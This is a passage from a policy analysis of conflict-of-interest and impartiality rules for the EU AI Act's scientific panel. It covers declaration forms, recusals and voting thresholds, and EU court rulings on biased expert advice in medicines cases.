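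The entry for her shares would look the same if they were worth €4 million. That is a serious gap, because the size of a holding largely determines whether it could sway her. EFSA's experts also supply the figures needed to work out how much each interest contributes to their annual earnings. If a seat on a company's board brings in more than 25 percent of an expert's earnings, EFSA treats it as employment. For each research project, experts state whether private money made up more than a quarter of the budget over the previous two years. With such figures, the Commission could tell whether our candidate could easily do without the foundation's grant.

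The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately. Someone with €9,000 in each of five labs would have €45,000 invested in the industry, more than our candidate's declared holding, but would have nothing to declare under question 4. The form also gives no valuation date, although shares in a private lab may have no market price between funding rounds. If a new round raised the value of her second holding above €10,000 during her term, she would have to declare it then, but she might not notice the change.

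She probably cannot always leave out the smaller holding. The Regulation takes precedence over the form, and it requires her to declare "any interest" that others may reasonably perceive as compromising, with no minimum value. She could mention the shares under Question 8, but a candidate who has just read that investments count from €10,000 will naturally conclude that €9,000 does not matter. EFSA's definition covers any economic stake, however small, except financial instruments over which the expert has no influence. That presumably exempts ordinary index funds but includes a few shares that someone chose to buy.

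If the founder of the foundation that gave the grant made his fortune as an early investor in a rival lab, the form would name the foundation but not the rival. This problem has already arisen elsewhere. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor's old investment does not prove that he wants anything from the researchers he funds, and some donors fund work critical of the companies that made them rich. But readers can't judge a donor's motives without knowing about the investment, and with the EU form they would have to trace it themselves.

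She has to judge whether to declare her husband's job. She probably should, because a restriction on a large model could reduce what its developer spends on computing. The question on family has no €10,000 threshold, so if her husband owned €9,000 of shares in his employer, she might have to declare them, although she could leave out the same holding if it were her own. If the couple had neither married nor registered their relationship, he would not count as family, and only question 8 would cover him.

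### Publication and updates

The Commission publishes members' forms but not those of unsuccessful candidates or people on the reserve list. It must also publish members' CVs. Its page on the panel has a single PDF with all the experts' biographies and declarations.

In the call's privacy statement, the European Commission says it publishes the declarations to allow public scrutiny, which it considers necessary for confidence in the experts' independence. In the same document, however, it promises technical measures to keep the forms out of search results. People who search for a member's name online are therefore unlikely to find her declaration unless they already know about the panel's page. This protects members' relatives, who did not apply to the panel but whose employers may be listed on the form. But it also makes former colleagues, who are among the few people able to notice a missing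 consultancy, less likely to come across the form.

A form stays online only while the member is in office, and the AI Office keeps the underlying data only for the panel's term. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation in case 1777/2020/KR on how the European Commission handled concerns* (2021) describes the trouble a similar practice caused in 2020. When an expert group on EU capital markets published its final report, the Commission closed the group and took its independent members' declarations offline to protect personal data. Those members had filled in a form with nearly the same headings as the panel's. A Member of the European Parliament who wanted to know the interests behind the group's recommendations had to do her own research. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, suggested keeping such forms public for as long as lawmakers were considering proposals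 based on the group's work.

The AI panel's work could likewise have effects after its members' terms end. If the panel issued an alert in spring 2028, any resulting fine might come after that point. The provider would then have good reason to examine the interests of the members who voted for the alert, but the Commission would no longer have to show their declarations.

Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change but do not have to renew them at fixed intervals. The European Ombudsman had suggested yearly updates for independent members of the Commission's expert groups, but the Commission did not add this to its rules. EFSA's experts file a new declaration every year and also declare relevant interests aloud at the start of each meeting. The European Medicines Agency's *2025* (2026), an annual report on the independence of the agency's experts and staff, describes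 the same yearly requirement for the experts who assess medicines.

Renewing declarations at fixed intervals matters because members may not think of a renewed grant or a growing shareholding as a change of circumstances. Over a two-year term, the AI Office would need to collect only sixty extra forms.

### How far the forms can be trusted

Members declare on their honour that their answers are true and complete to the best of their knowledge. According to the privacy statement, the AI Office also checks publicly available information, such as publications, for possible conflicts when selecting members. Scientific papers usually name the authors' employers and funders, so this check could reveal an undeclared grant, but it would hardly ever reveal shares. Neither the call nor the Regulation requires the Office to repeat the check after appointment.

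An inquiry into another part of the Commission gives some reason to doubt such checks. In December 2024, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* examined how the Commission vetted the experts who assess European Defence Fund projects. The Commission relied largely on what the experts had submitted and seemed to make only limited use of public sources. The Ombudsman's staff inspected three cases in which officials had asked an expert for more information. In all three, the warning sign was probably already in what the expert had submitted. The contracts allowed audits, but the Commission had not carried out any by the time it replied to the inquiry.

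The defence fund's experts did not have to declare financial or family interests in detail. The Ombudsman recommended a full declaration and pointed to the Commission's expert groups as a model, so the AI panel already has the kind of form she wanted. It is unknown whether the AI Office searches more thoroughly than the defence officials did.

In 2025, the European Medicines Agency compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46 declarations, or 4.9 percent. Fifteen experts had left out recent work, listed on their CVs, for a drug or medical device company. Another 14 had omitted their current research organisation, which the agency had only just begun to require, and ten had declared something they didn't need to. At the same rates, sixty AI experts would submit about three faulty declarations, one of which would omit a tie to a company.

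The agency also examined a random sample of 225 committee members and other experts. In 17 cases, it found inconsistencies between a declaration and a CV or between versions of a declaration. None of the problems in the sample had allowed someone with a competing interest to join a meeting or discussion from which the rules excluded them. However, comparing two documents cannot reveal an interest that the expert left out of both.

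In American medicine, doctors' disclosures can be checked against an independent source, a public database called Open Payments, to which drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) compared the database with the disclosures of 1,380 doctors who presented work at an orthopaedic surgeons' conference in 2019, and found inconsistencies for 482 of them, or 35 percent.

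*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* did the same for surgeons at meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of 683 authors, 165 had company ties that the study classed as significant, and 82 of those had declared nothing. Nearly half of the other 83 had left out at least one company that had paid them.

These rates probably overstate what to expect from the AI panel. No official examines conference speakers' forms as part of a selection process, and a mismatch can come from a company's mistake or a difference in categories. Still, the surgeons' studies found far more discrepancies than the medicines agency did, surely in part because the researchers had records from the companies. No comparable public register exists for payments by AI developers, so only the AI Office could run such a test on the panel, and it would have to ask the companies.

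### What happens after an omission

The AI Office can dismiss a member who fails to declare an interest, but the Regulation sets no scale of penalties and does not distinguish between forgetting to declare an interest and hiding it. It also gives the member no hearing or appeal. The panel's rules of procedure must cover how to apply the independence requirements, so they could fill some of these gaps.

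The European Medicines Agency's *Breach of trust procedure for competing interests and disclosure of confidential information* (2025) sets out a fuller system. An expert suspected of an omission has 14 days to explain it, and the agency can suspend an expert who does not reply. If the omission appears intentional or grossly negligent, the agency can open a formal procedure, with a hearing before a special board and a right of appeal. The board can exclude the expert for a set period. Whatever the outcome, the agency can review the scientific work in which the expert took part and have a committee redo an assessment. A similar review of the AI panel's alerts and opinions would be just as valuable, but the Implementing Regulation does not mention one.

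The agency reserves its formal procedure for the worst cases. In 2025, it investigated two experts who had failed to declare interests incompatible with their work. The first had a financial interest, and the second was consulting for a drug company. The agency concluded that neither had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and it opened no formal procedure. The first expert gave up the interest, and the second stopped working for the agency while the consultancy lasted. Public embarrassment may well deter academics more than any formal penalty, which is another reason to make published forms easy to find.

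Even complete and honest declarations protect against conflicts of interest only if officials act on them. In the capital markets case, the Commission's evaluators gave five of the twelve supposedly independent members a score of zero, the worst possible, for conflicts of interest. The Commission appointed all five without restrictions, which the Ombudsman found to be maladministration. The declarations did not prevent the appointments, but they left a record that the Ombudsman could use to criticise the Commission's decision.

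In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues also argue that disclosure is insufficient without a standing conflicts committee and rules on when members must step aside. When they wrote in July 2026, the UN panel had published no declarations by individual members. The EU panel is well ahead of it on disclosure, and the AI Office already has a duty to manage conflicts.

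A government can also require an expert to give up an interest. According to the UK government, the chair of its AI Safety Institute agreed to sell his investments in Anthropic and three other AI companies because they conflicted with the institute's work. The public then did not need to know how large the holdings were or guess whether they affected his judgement. A requirement to sell would be harder to apply to sixty part-time advisers, some of whom might own shares in private labs and be unable to sell them freely. Our candidate could keep her €40,000 of shares unless the Commission made selling them a condition of her appointment, which the call does not list among its measures for dealing with conflicts.

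## When a declared interest becomes a conflict

The European Commission states in its guidance on the declaration form that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict of interest. Its departments review each answer and decide whether a conflict exists.

### The test for a conflict

The call defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which a person's interest "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" their capacity to act independently and in the public interest when advising the Commission on the subject of the panel's work.

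Because of the word "may", a reasonable perception of influence is enough, and the Commission does not have to prove that an interest has influenced anyone or even doubt the expert's honesty. The call leaves open whose perception counts, which could decide many cases. A grant from a large technology company may seem normal to the recipient's fellow computer scientists but suspicious to a journalist. The EU courts' own standard for doubts about bias binds the Commission however the call defines a conflict.

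The definition covers more than ties to providers. A stake in a publisher suing a lab, or a post at a charity campaigning against a certain kind of model, could affect an expert's capacity to act in the public interest.

Whether an interest creates a conflict also depends on the task, so the same interest can rule a member out of one task but not another. The call contains no worked examples, but the test would probably give these results for the researcher who owns €40,000 of shares in a lab.

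| Task | Do her shares create a conflict? |
|---|---|
| An alert about the lab's own model | Almost certainly, because a sanction could reduce their value |
| An alert about a competitor's model | Probably, because her lab could gain the competitor's customers |
| A benchmark that the AI Office will use on every lab's models | Possibly, because its design could favour her lab, though the effect on the shares is hard to predict |
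| Helping a national authority to check another company's recruitment software | Probably not, unless the software runs on her lab's model |

Excluding an expert only from work on her own lab would be too narrow, because few companies build the most advanced models and trouble for one can help the others. But if officials excluded her from every case about a leading lab, she would miss much of the panel's most important work, and the Commission might do better to give the seat to someone else.

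The definition of a conflict is worded almost identically to Article 10(3) of the Implementing Regulation, which describes the interests that experts must declare. On a strict reading, almost every such interest is already a conflict. The Commission's principle makes sense because the form covers more than the Regulation does, including past jobs that nobody could object to.

Unlike the earlier questions, the form's last two cover family interests and other matters that "could be seen as undermining your independence", so a candidate who answers yes to either has nearly conceded a conflict. The Commission can still clear her, because someone could see a problem where no reasonable person would. But a cautious candidate who mentions a remote tie under question 8 may look worse than one who decides it is not worth mentioning.

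### What the Commission can do about a conflict

If the Commission finds no conflict, the candidate is eligible for appointment. If it finds one, the guidance requires it, "depending on the specific circumstances", either to refuse to appoint the candidate and tell her the outcome of its assessment, or to appoint her with restrictions.

The guidance does not allow the Commission to appoint a candidate with a conflict and impose no restrictions, as it did with five members of its expert group on capital markets. But it gives no criteria for choosing between refusing a candidate and appointing them with restrictions. The Commission could treat a candidate with a large shareholding the same as one with a small grant, or treat two similar candidates differently.

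The guidance lists several restrictions, which the Commission can combine:

- **Exclusion from meetings.** The member does not attend certain meetings at all.
- **Exclusion from activities.** The member takes no part in certain work, such as drafting an opinion or a recommendation.
- **No discussion.** The member stays silent on certain agenda items.
- **No vote.** The member does not vote on those items.

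Barring a member with a conflict of interest only from voting would achieve little. A respected specialist who speaks against an alert could change several colleagues' minds, which matters more than her own vote. Even if she may neither speak nor vote, she can still hear what the panel plans to do about a company in which she has a stake. That can be prevented only by excluding her from the meeting and withholding the papers from her.

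The public may never learn which restrictions apply. Article 12 of the Regulation lists what the Secretariat must publish, but it does not mention the Commission's assessments or any restrictions. Someone who finds a shareholding on a member's form therefore cannot tell whether the Commission judged it harmless, restricted the member's work or overlooked it. Publishing one line per restricted member would solve this without revealing more about the member's finances.

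### The Snabe appointment

The Commission faced a much more public dispute over conflicts of interest in the week it announced the panel. On 3 June 2026, it named Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. According to MLex's *Siemens chairman appointed as new artificial intelligence advisor to EU heads* (2026), the post is unpaid and runs until March 2027, and Snabe will advise Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen on how to get the most out of AI across the EU.

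Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, described a backlash against von der Leyen's choice of AI envoy in Brussels, where Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, reported that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about a possible conflict. On 10 June, a group of organisations asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), described a risk of conflict "that cannot be mitigated".

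By then, the Commission had taken the position that there was no conflict. Cuomo (2026) reported on 5 June that Snabe did not have to give up the Siemens chair. He would suspend his seats on several other boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Commission also mentioned safeguards to "limit the risks" of conflicts after he leaves the post. A spokesperson argued that the role concerned industrial uses of AI and innovation, not legislation or regulation, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*.

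The rule for special advisers, as the letter quotes it, looks stricter than the panel's. The responsible Commissioner must ensure "no conflict of interest" between the adviser's future duties and any outside activities, whereas the panel's rules allow the Commission to appoint someone with a conflict and restrict their work. But whether an adviser has a conflict depends on how the Commission describes the duties. An envoy with no say over regulation has fewer duties that could clash with his role at Siemens. The Commission has less freedom to describe the panel's duties so narrowly, because the Act lists the panel's tasks and most concern enforcement.

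The panel's definition also includes reasonable perceptions, which the quoted rule does not mention. If Snabe had applied to the panel, officials would have had to consider whether the critics' doubts were reasonable, even if they themselves were sure of his integrity. But he would almost certainly have failed at an earlier stage. Google and C3.ai sell AI systems, and Siemens builds AI into its industrial products, so all three are very likely providers. A chairman is hardly independent of the company he chairs, whether or not he counts as an employee.

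### Conflicts that arise during the term

The guidance treats restrictions as conditions of appointment, but a member may inherit shares or marry a lab's employee a year into the term. Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation makes the Secretariat responsible for identifying and managing potential conflicts. The Act also requires the AI Office to set up systems and procedures to do this, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. The Regulation does not describe these procedures, and none of its articles expressly allows the Secretariat to stop a member from voting. To do so, the Secretariat would have to rely on its general duty to manage conflicts, the call's guidance or the panel's own rules of procedure.

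The clearest safeguard applies when the Commission chooses a rapporteur or contributor. Under Article 7(1), it consults the Chair and considers possible conflicts along with expertise, availability and security concerns. A possible conflict is only one factor, so the Commission could knowingly choose a member with a minor tie if nobody else on the panel understood the subject as well. The Regulation has no rule for conflicts involving the Chair. The Vice-Chair could presumably step in, although the Regulation gives that post no duties.

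The safeguard does not cover work that members start themselves. They may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert, and since nobody appoints them to do so, nobody has to check for conflicts first. A member with shares in one lab could draft an alert about that lab's main competitor. The Secretariat might notice the conflict, and colleagues could look up the member's declaration before voting, but the Regulation does not require either of them to check before the draft reaches the panel.

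Under Article 7(4), a member the Commission hires to evaluate a model gives up any panel task that the evaluation could bias. But the rule covers only tasks the member has at the time, and a vote probably does not count as one. Suppose a member tests a model for the Commission and finds it safe, and a colleague then proposes an alert about it. She has a professional reason to vote against the alert, because it would imply that she had missed something.

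The Commission also has to consider only how the evaluation might affect the panel task, not how the panel task might affect the evaluation. A member who has spent months drafting an alert about a model may want her tests to confirm the alert. Article 7(4) would let her carry out the evaluation as long as it did not harm her work on the panel.

A member who cannot continue a task because of a conflict must notify the Commission, which gives the task to someone else. Article 7(3) requires this whenever an expert can no longer do the work effectively. That wording is broad enough to include conflicts, though it does not mention them.

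### When the Commission can dismiss a member

Dismissal is optional under Article 10(5) and under Article 4(2), which covers experts who no longer meet the conditions on independence and confidentiality. This flexibility is sensible because a member who forgot to report a small grant should not face the same penalty as one who secretly worked for a lab.

It is less clear whether the Commission can dismiss a member who has a conflict but has broken no rule. Article 10(5) applies only when a member fails to meet an obligation, such as the duty to stay independent of providers or to update her declaration. Suppose a member's husband takes a senior job at a lab. She has no job or contract with the lab herself, and she meets the Regulation's disclosure requirement by declaring his job the same day. The Commission could argue that she is no longer independent of a provider in the Act's sense, which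 would bring her within Article 4(2). That argument would be weaker if her husband had joined a foundation or publisher that isn't a provider.

The call also allows the Commission to dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations. This could include a member whom the Secretariat has to exclude from most discussions. Otherwise, the Commission would have to manage the conflict with restrictions until the member's term ends.

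When the Commission picks a replacement from the reserve list for the rest of the term, it must aim to preserve the panel's expertise, geographic representation and gender balance. This could be difficult if the departing member is the only one from their country, as with Malta and Cyprus, and the reserve list has no suitable candidate from that country.

The Regulation provides for a replacement only after a dismissal. It also lets the Commission "dismiss" a member who has resigned, apparently so that the same procedure can fill the seat. A member who steps aside from a single case keeps her seat, and nobody votes in her place.

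### How recusals affect the votes

Members who step aside still count towards the voting thresholds, because the Regulation sets both thresholds as a share "of the members of the scientific panel", not of the members present or the votes cast. On a panel of 60, an alert therefore needs 31 votes and an information request needs 20, however many members have stepped aside.

On this reading, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against. The table shows what share of the remaining members must agree.

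| Members recused | Members left to vote | Share needed for an alert (31 votes) | Share needed for an information request (20 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 6 | 54 | 57% | 37% |
| 12 | 48 | 65% | 42% |
| 20 | 40 | 78% | 50% |
| 29 | 31 | 100% | 65% |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 67% |

With 12 members recused, 18 of the remaining 48 can block an alert by voting against it, abstaining or missing the meeting. Blocking one takes 30 members when nobody is recused. If the panel counted only the 48 members entitled to vote, an alert would need 25 votes and an information request 16.

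Twelve recusals would be a lot for an alert about one model. But a large technology company may support many university research groups at once, so the number could rise quickly if the Secretariat treated each grant as a conflict. It would then be hardest to issue alerts about the companies with the widest ties to academia.

Because of how votes are counted, recusal also protects a provider from members biased against it much better than it protects the public from members biased in the provider's favor. Suppose a member owns shares in the lab under review and would have voted against the alert to protect them. If she steps aside, the alert still needs 31 votes from the other 59 members, as it would have if she had voted no. Her recusal helps only by keeping her out of the discussion. But if a member with shares in a competitor would have voted for the alert, her recusal removes a vote for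 it.

Unlike recusal, dismissal presumably reduces the number of members used to calculate a majority, because a dismissed expert is no longer on the panel. If the Commission dismissed 12 members and had not yet replaced them, 25 votes out of 48 would be a majority. Given this difference, the drafters probably did not have recusals in mind when they set the thresholds.

The panel probably cannot solve the problem in its rules of procedure. Article 18(1) allows it to add "more specific procedures" for alerts but requires "at least" a simple majority of the members, which suggests that the panel can raise the threshold but not lower it. The panel could try to define "members" as those entitled to vote on the matter, but a provider facing an alert backed by only 25 votes would then have an obvious argument that the alert was invalid. It would be safer for the Commission to amend the Regulation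 so that both thresholds exclude recused members.

Until then, the Secretariat must weigh two risks each time it considers a recusal. If it lets a member with a doubtful tie vote, the provider may accuse the panel of bias. If it excludes everyone with a remote connection, it may block an alert that most of the unbiased members support. Limiting restrictions to serious conflicts would reduce the second risk. Choosing members with few ties would also reduce it, which is part of the case for eliminating conflicts instead of managing them.

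### The panel's rules of procedure

Under Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation, the Secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, and the panel adopts them by a simple majority of its members with the Secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover voting and the application of the independence requirements, and the Secretariat must publish them without undue delay.

It is unclear whether the panel has adopted rules of procedure. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to members' declarations of interests, confidentiality and commitment but does not mention such rules. Neither does the Commission's account of the meeting on 23 November. The Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

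By then, the panel had contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not described how it handled conflicts in that work, or whether any member stepped aside. The thresholds do not apply to such informal advice because it needs no vote, but a member with a stake in either company could still have influenced the questions.

The rules could settle practical matters the Regulation leaves open, such as whether members must announce conflicts at the start of a meeting, who resolves disagreements between a member and the Secretariat, and whether the minutes record who left the room. They must also address the "silence procedure", a written procedure in which a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline. If the panel used it for alerts and counted silence as support, a recused member's silence would count as a vote in favour unless the rules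 excluded it.

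## Impartiality: what EU courts require of expert advice

Article 68 requires members to be both independent and impartial, and a member can meet one requirement without the other. Independence concerns her ties to providers, while impartiality requires that she has not made up her mind before seeing the evidence and that nobody has good reason to suspect she has. An engineer who works for a provider might assess its model fairly and still not be independent. A professor who has never taken money from industry is independent of every provider, but if she calls for a ban on a provider's model the week before the panel examines it, the provider may reasonably doubt her impartiality.

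The Commission would have to treat providers impartially even if the AI Act did not mention impartiality. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, gives everyone, including companies, the right to have EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies handle their affairs impartially. In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), a judgment about a refused medicine, the Court of Justice of the EU divided this duty into two parts. The subjective part forbids personal prejudice in the people who handle a case. The objective part requires the institution to offer enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias".

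The objective part is much easier for a company to use, because the company only has to point to a situation that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the procedure. It does not have to show what anyone thought or said. The doubt must be "legitimate", so a losing company's suspicions are not enough.

### D & A Pharma: an expert who worked on a rival drug

In June 2018, the French laboratory D & A Pharma applied to the European Medicines Agency to sell Hopveus, a drug against alcohol dependence. The agency's committee on human medicines gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult the agency's standing advisory group on psychiatry, but the committee convened a temporary group of experts instead. The committee's second opinion, in April 2020, was also unfavourable, and in July the Commission, which takes the final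 decision on medicines, refused the application.

The company objected to two members of the temporary group. "Expert A" was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. "Expert B" was the principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, another drug for alcohol dependence, owned by Adial Pharmaceuticals.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, dismissed the company's case in March 2022. It reasoned that the experts had reached their conclusions as a group, that neither of the two had led the group, and that the company could not identify any biased remark. It also held that the drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for patients who wanted to stop.

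On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected all of this reasoning. It held that any member of a small confidential group may sway the discussion, whether or not she leads it, and that a joint conclusion does not remove her influence. One member with a conflict of interest is therefore enough to taint the procedure. The Court also held that a company cannot be expected to prove bias from discussions it is not allowed to hear. The General Court should have considered everything that could make the two drugs compete, since a doctor might switch a patient from one to the other as the symptoms changed. The Court added that a refusal of a rival drug was likely to be of "considerable commercial interest" to the company behind an investigator's trial.

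The agency's conflict policy let a principal investigator join the discussion of a drug as long as she left before the final deliberations and the vote. The Court held that the agency could not apply this rule to someone working on a rival product. It accepted that the agency has broad discretion to balance impartiality against the need for good scientists, but said the agency may not impose inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

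The Court also annulled the Commission's refusal, but for a different reason. The agency had promised in its published guidelines to consult the relevant standing group whenever an applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had done so, but the committee convened a temporary group without first finding that the drug fell mainly outside psychiatry. The Court treated this as a breach of an essential procedural requirement, which was enough to annul the refusal.

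The two findings are easy to confuse because the Court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), has only the conflict of interest in its headline. The Court did not have to decide whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals. Its statements on conflicts are still authoritative, because it relied on them to set aside the General Court's judgment. It also cited *August Wolff* (2019), a ruling under which a committee member's conflict can make the Commission's final decision unlawful.

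### Pharma Mar: professors at a university hospital

Nine months before D & A Pharma, the Court had decided a case in which a company asked for stricter impartiality than EU law requires. Pharma Mar, a Spanish cancer drug company, had applied to sell Aplidin, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The agency's committee advised against it in December 2017. During the re-examination, the committee consulted its oncology advisory group, which met in March 2018 with five core members, six additional experts and two patient representatives. The committee then upheld its opinion, and the Commission refused the application in July 2018.

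Two professors in the advisory group worked for a university institute based in a university hospital. One had chaired the meeting, and the other had declared that he was involved in developing rival products. The hospital also controlled a cell therapy centre that met the agency's definition of a pharmaceutical company. Pharma Mar argued that the whole hospital was therefore a pharmaceutical company and that both professors worked for the industry. The General Court agreed and annulled the refusal in October 2020.

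The Commission and the agency accepted that result and prepared to examine the drug again, but Germany and Estonia appealed. They were concerned about the effect on expert groups in general, which they illustrated with staff numbers. The university hospital in Tartu, the only one in Estonia, employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. The Charité in Berlin employed 20,900, of whom at most a hundred worked in its commercial manufacturing units.

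The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) sided with the two governments. The agency's policy excluded research organisations from its definition of a pharmaceutical company. The Court held that university hospitals counted as research organisations, even if they owned a small manufacturing unit, because they mostly do non-profit research and do not market medicines. Treating them as pharmaceutical companies would risk leaving the agency short of experts in some fields, since university and hospital staff were the largest part of its network. The manufacturing unit's own employees and collaborators remained excluded as experts.

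In *Pharma Mar*, the Court set aside the General Court's judgment because of the mistake about the hospital and sent the case back. It did not decide the argument about rival products or find that the two professors were impartial. The judgment therefore establishes only that a hospital's small drug unit does not call into question the impartiality of everyone who works there.

The ruling matters for the AI panel's many academics, whose universities may count as providers. It supports the view that the provider bar depends on a member's own role in the university, but only indirectly. The Court was interpreting a medicines policy with an express exception for research organisations, and the AI Act's definition of a provider has no exception that broad. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing a policy for the panel based on the unit in which a member works.

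### Leqembi and the agency's new policy

The D & A Pharma judgment of 14 March 2024 disrupted another drug's approval within days. On 11 March, the agency's advisory group on neurology had met to discuss Leqembi, an Alzheimer's treatment from Eisai and Biogen. According to Alzheimer Europe (2024), the agency annulled the group's advice because of what the judgment meant for its conflict-of-interest policy, and a hearing with Eisai planned for 19 March did not take place. Pink Sheet's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) called the impact "unprecedented".

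The agency repeated the meeting before any company sued, which was far less work than defending a decision in court for years and perhaps losing. The panel could likewise withdraw an alert and vote again without the member who had the conflict of interest.

Leqembi's later history does not clearly show whether the first group's advice was biased. The agency's committee recommended against the drug in July 2024 because it judged that the side effects outweighed the modest benefits, according to pharmaphorum's *After delay, Alzheimer's drug Leqembi gets green light in EU*. The agency later supported the drug for a narrower group of patients, and the Commission authorised it for that group in April 2025.

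The European Medicines Agency (2024) also rewrote its rules, adopting a new policy in December 2024 and applying it from May 2025. The policy cites both judgments and restricts who may sit in advisory groups. It treats a research organisation much as the Court did in *Pharma Mar*. A unit that makes medicines may count as a company, but the rest of the organisation does not. The agency's *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025) lists a uniform three-year cooling-off period, where one applies.

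Unlike the AI panel's rules, the policy also distinguishes between kinds of industry funding for academic research. A scientist who develops a medicine at her university under an agreement with a company has a direct interest, as she would if she worked for the company or owned its shares. A company grant to her institution that supports her work is usually an indirect interest. An equivalent rule for AI would distinguish a professor who builds a model with an AI lab from one whose group receives a lab's grant for unrelated research.

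In its *Overview of comments received on the draft revision of EMA's Policy* (2025), the European Medicines Agency warned that the stricter conflict-of-interest rules could make it harder to find outside specialists. It expected little effect on its main committees, whose members are mostly long-serving employees of national authorities. The agency can still hear people with conflicts as "expert witnesses". The AI panel can similarly invite outsiders to a hearing and then discuss the matter without them.

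### How a provider could challenge a decision

No court has ruled on the scientific panel, so any account of how these cases would apply to it is analysis by analogy.

Suppose 35 panel members vote to issue an alert about a lab's model. The AI Office reviews the alert, and the Commission orders the lab to restrict the model. The lab then discovers that a member who helped draft the alert was running a research project funded by the lab's main competitor. Her university had signed the contract, so she had not breached the provider bar, and nobody had restricted her work.

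The lab could not sue the panel. In the Hopveus case, the General Court found the action against the medicines agency inadmissible, because only the Commission had taken a decision. But it still examined the agency's procedure, since the Commission had relied on the agency's opinion. Our lab would likewise ask the General Court to annul the Commission's order under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It would have two months from notification to do so, which is a good reason to read the members' declarations immediately. Its argument would go as follows:

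1. Article 41 of the Charter binds the Commission when it enforces the AI Act.
2. The alert was part of the procedure that led to the Commission's order.
3. The member's project gave rise to a legitimate doubt about her impartiality.
4. Her participation tainted the alert, whatever she said and however the others voted.
5. The defect in the alert makes the order unlawful.

The first premise is certain, and the third is strong on these facts because the member's position resembles Expert B's. She was running research for a company that stood to gain from a decision against its rival. The lab would also find it easier than D & A Pharma did to show that the products compete, since many customers can switch from one chatbot to another in an afternoon. A small grant that ended four years ago would be a much weaker basis for doubt.

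The fourth premise comes almost directly from the D & A Pharma judgment. The Commission would concentrate its defence on the second and fifth.

If the lab won, the court would annul the decision but could not tell the Commission how to take a new one, as the Court of Justice confirmed when D & A Pharma asked it to order a meeting of the psychiatry group. The Commission could therefore repeat the procedure without the member and reach the same result. Fines are an exception, because the AI Act lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase them itself. The delay could still be valuable to a company whose products change every few months. D & A Pharma needed almost four years to get the refusal annulled.

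This kind of review also protects only against bias that harms providers. If a member with shares in a lab persuades her colleagues not to issue an alert, the Commission takes no decision, so there is nothing to challenge. The Secretariat therefore has a stronger legal incentive to exclude members who might be too hard on a provider than members who might be too lenient.

### Where the comparison with medicines is weakest

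The Commission's simplest defence, that the panel only advises, would probably fail. The experts in the Hopveus case also only advised. They gave their opinion to a committee, whose opinion became the agency's, and the Commission then decided. The Court still held that they had a "potentially decisive influence". The panel is closer to the decision than they were, because its alerts go directly to the AI Office.

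A better defence is that an alert needs a majority, although the Court's reasoning in *Pharma Mar* concerned influence over the discussion. The oncology group in that case had 13 participants, and one person can dominate a meeting of that size more easily than a panel of 60. If 35 members supported the alert and 31 votes were enough, it would also have passed without the member's vote. But she helped write the draft that the others read, and subtracting her vote would not remove her arguments from it. The defence would work better for a member who only voted and never spoke, although the Court made no express exception for such a member.

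The Commission's strongest argument is that the AI Office makes its own assessment. In the Aplidin case, the Commission's refusal simply annexed scientific conclusions consistent with the committee's opinion, whereas the AI Office can investigate the model itself. If it did so thoroughly, the alert would be little more than a tip, and a tip from a biased source can lead to a sound case. Authorities often act on complaints from a company's competitors, and no one concludes from this that the authorities are biased.

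The lab could reply that the AI Act gives the panel this power because its members are supposed to be impartial, and that the AI Office will trust an alert more than a competitor's complaint. It could also point out that panel members later advise on the measures. How convincing these arguments are would depend on what the member did.

| The member's part in the case | Strength of the lab's argument |
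|---|---|
| Suggested a question for the AI Office to ask the lab | Weak, because the Office chooses its questions and the lab supplies the answers |
| Voted for the alert without joining the discussion | Fairly weak, especially if the majority was large |
| Drafted the alert | Strong if the Commission's decision repeats its reasoning, weaker if the AI Office gathered its own evidence |
| Advised on the measures as rapporteur | Strong, because her advice directly concerns what the Commission should do to the lab |
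| Tested the model for the Commission | Very strong if the decision relies on her results |

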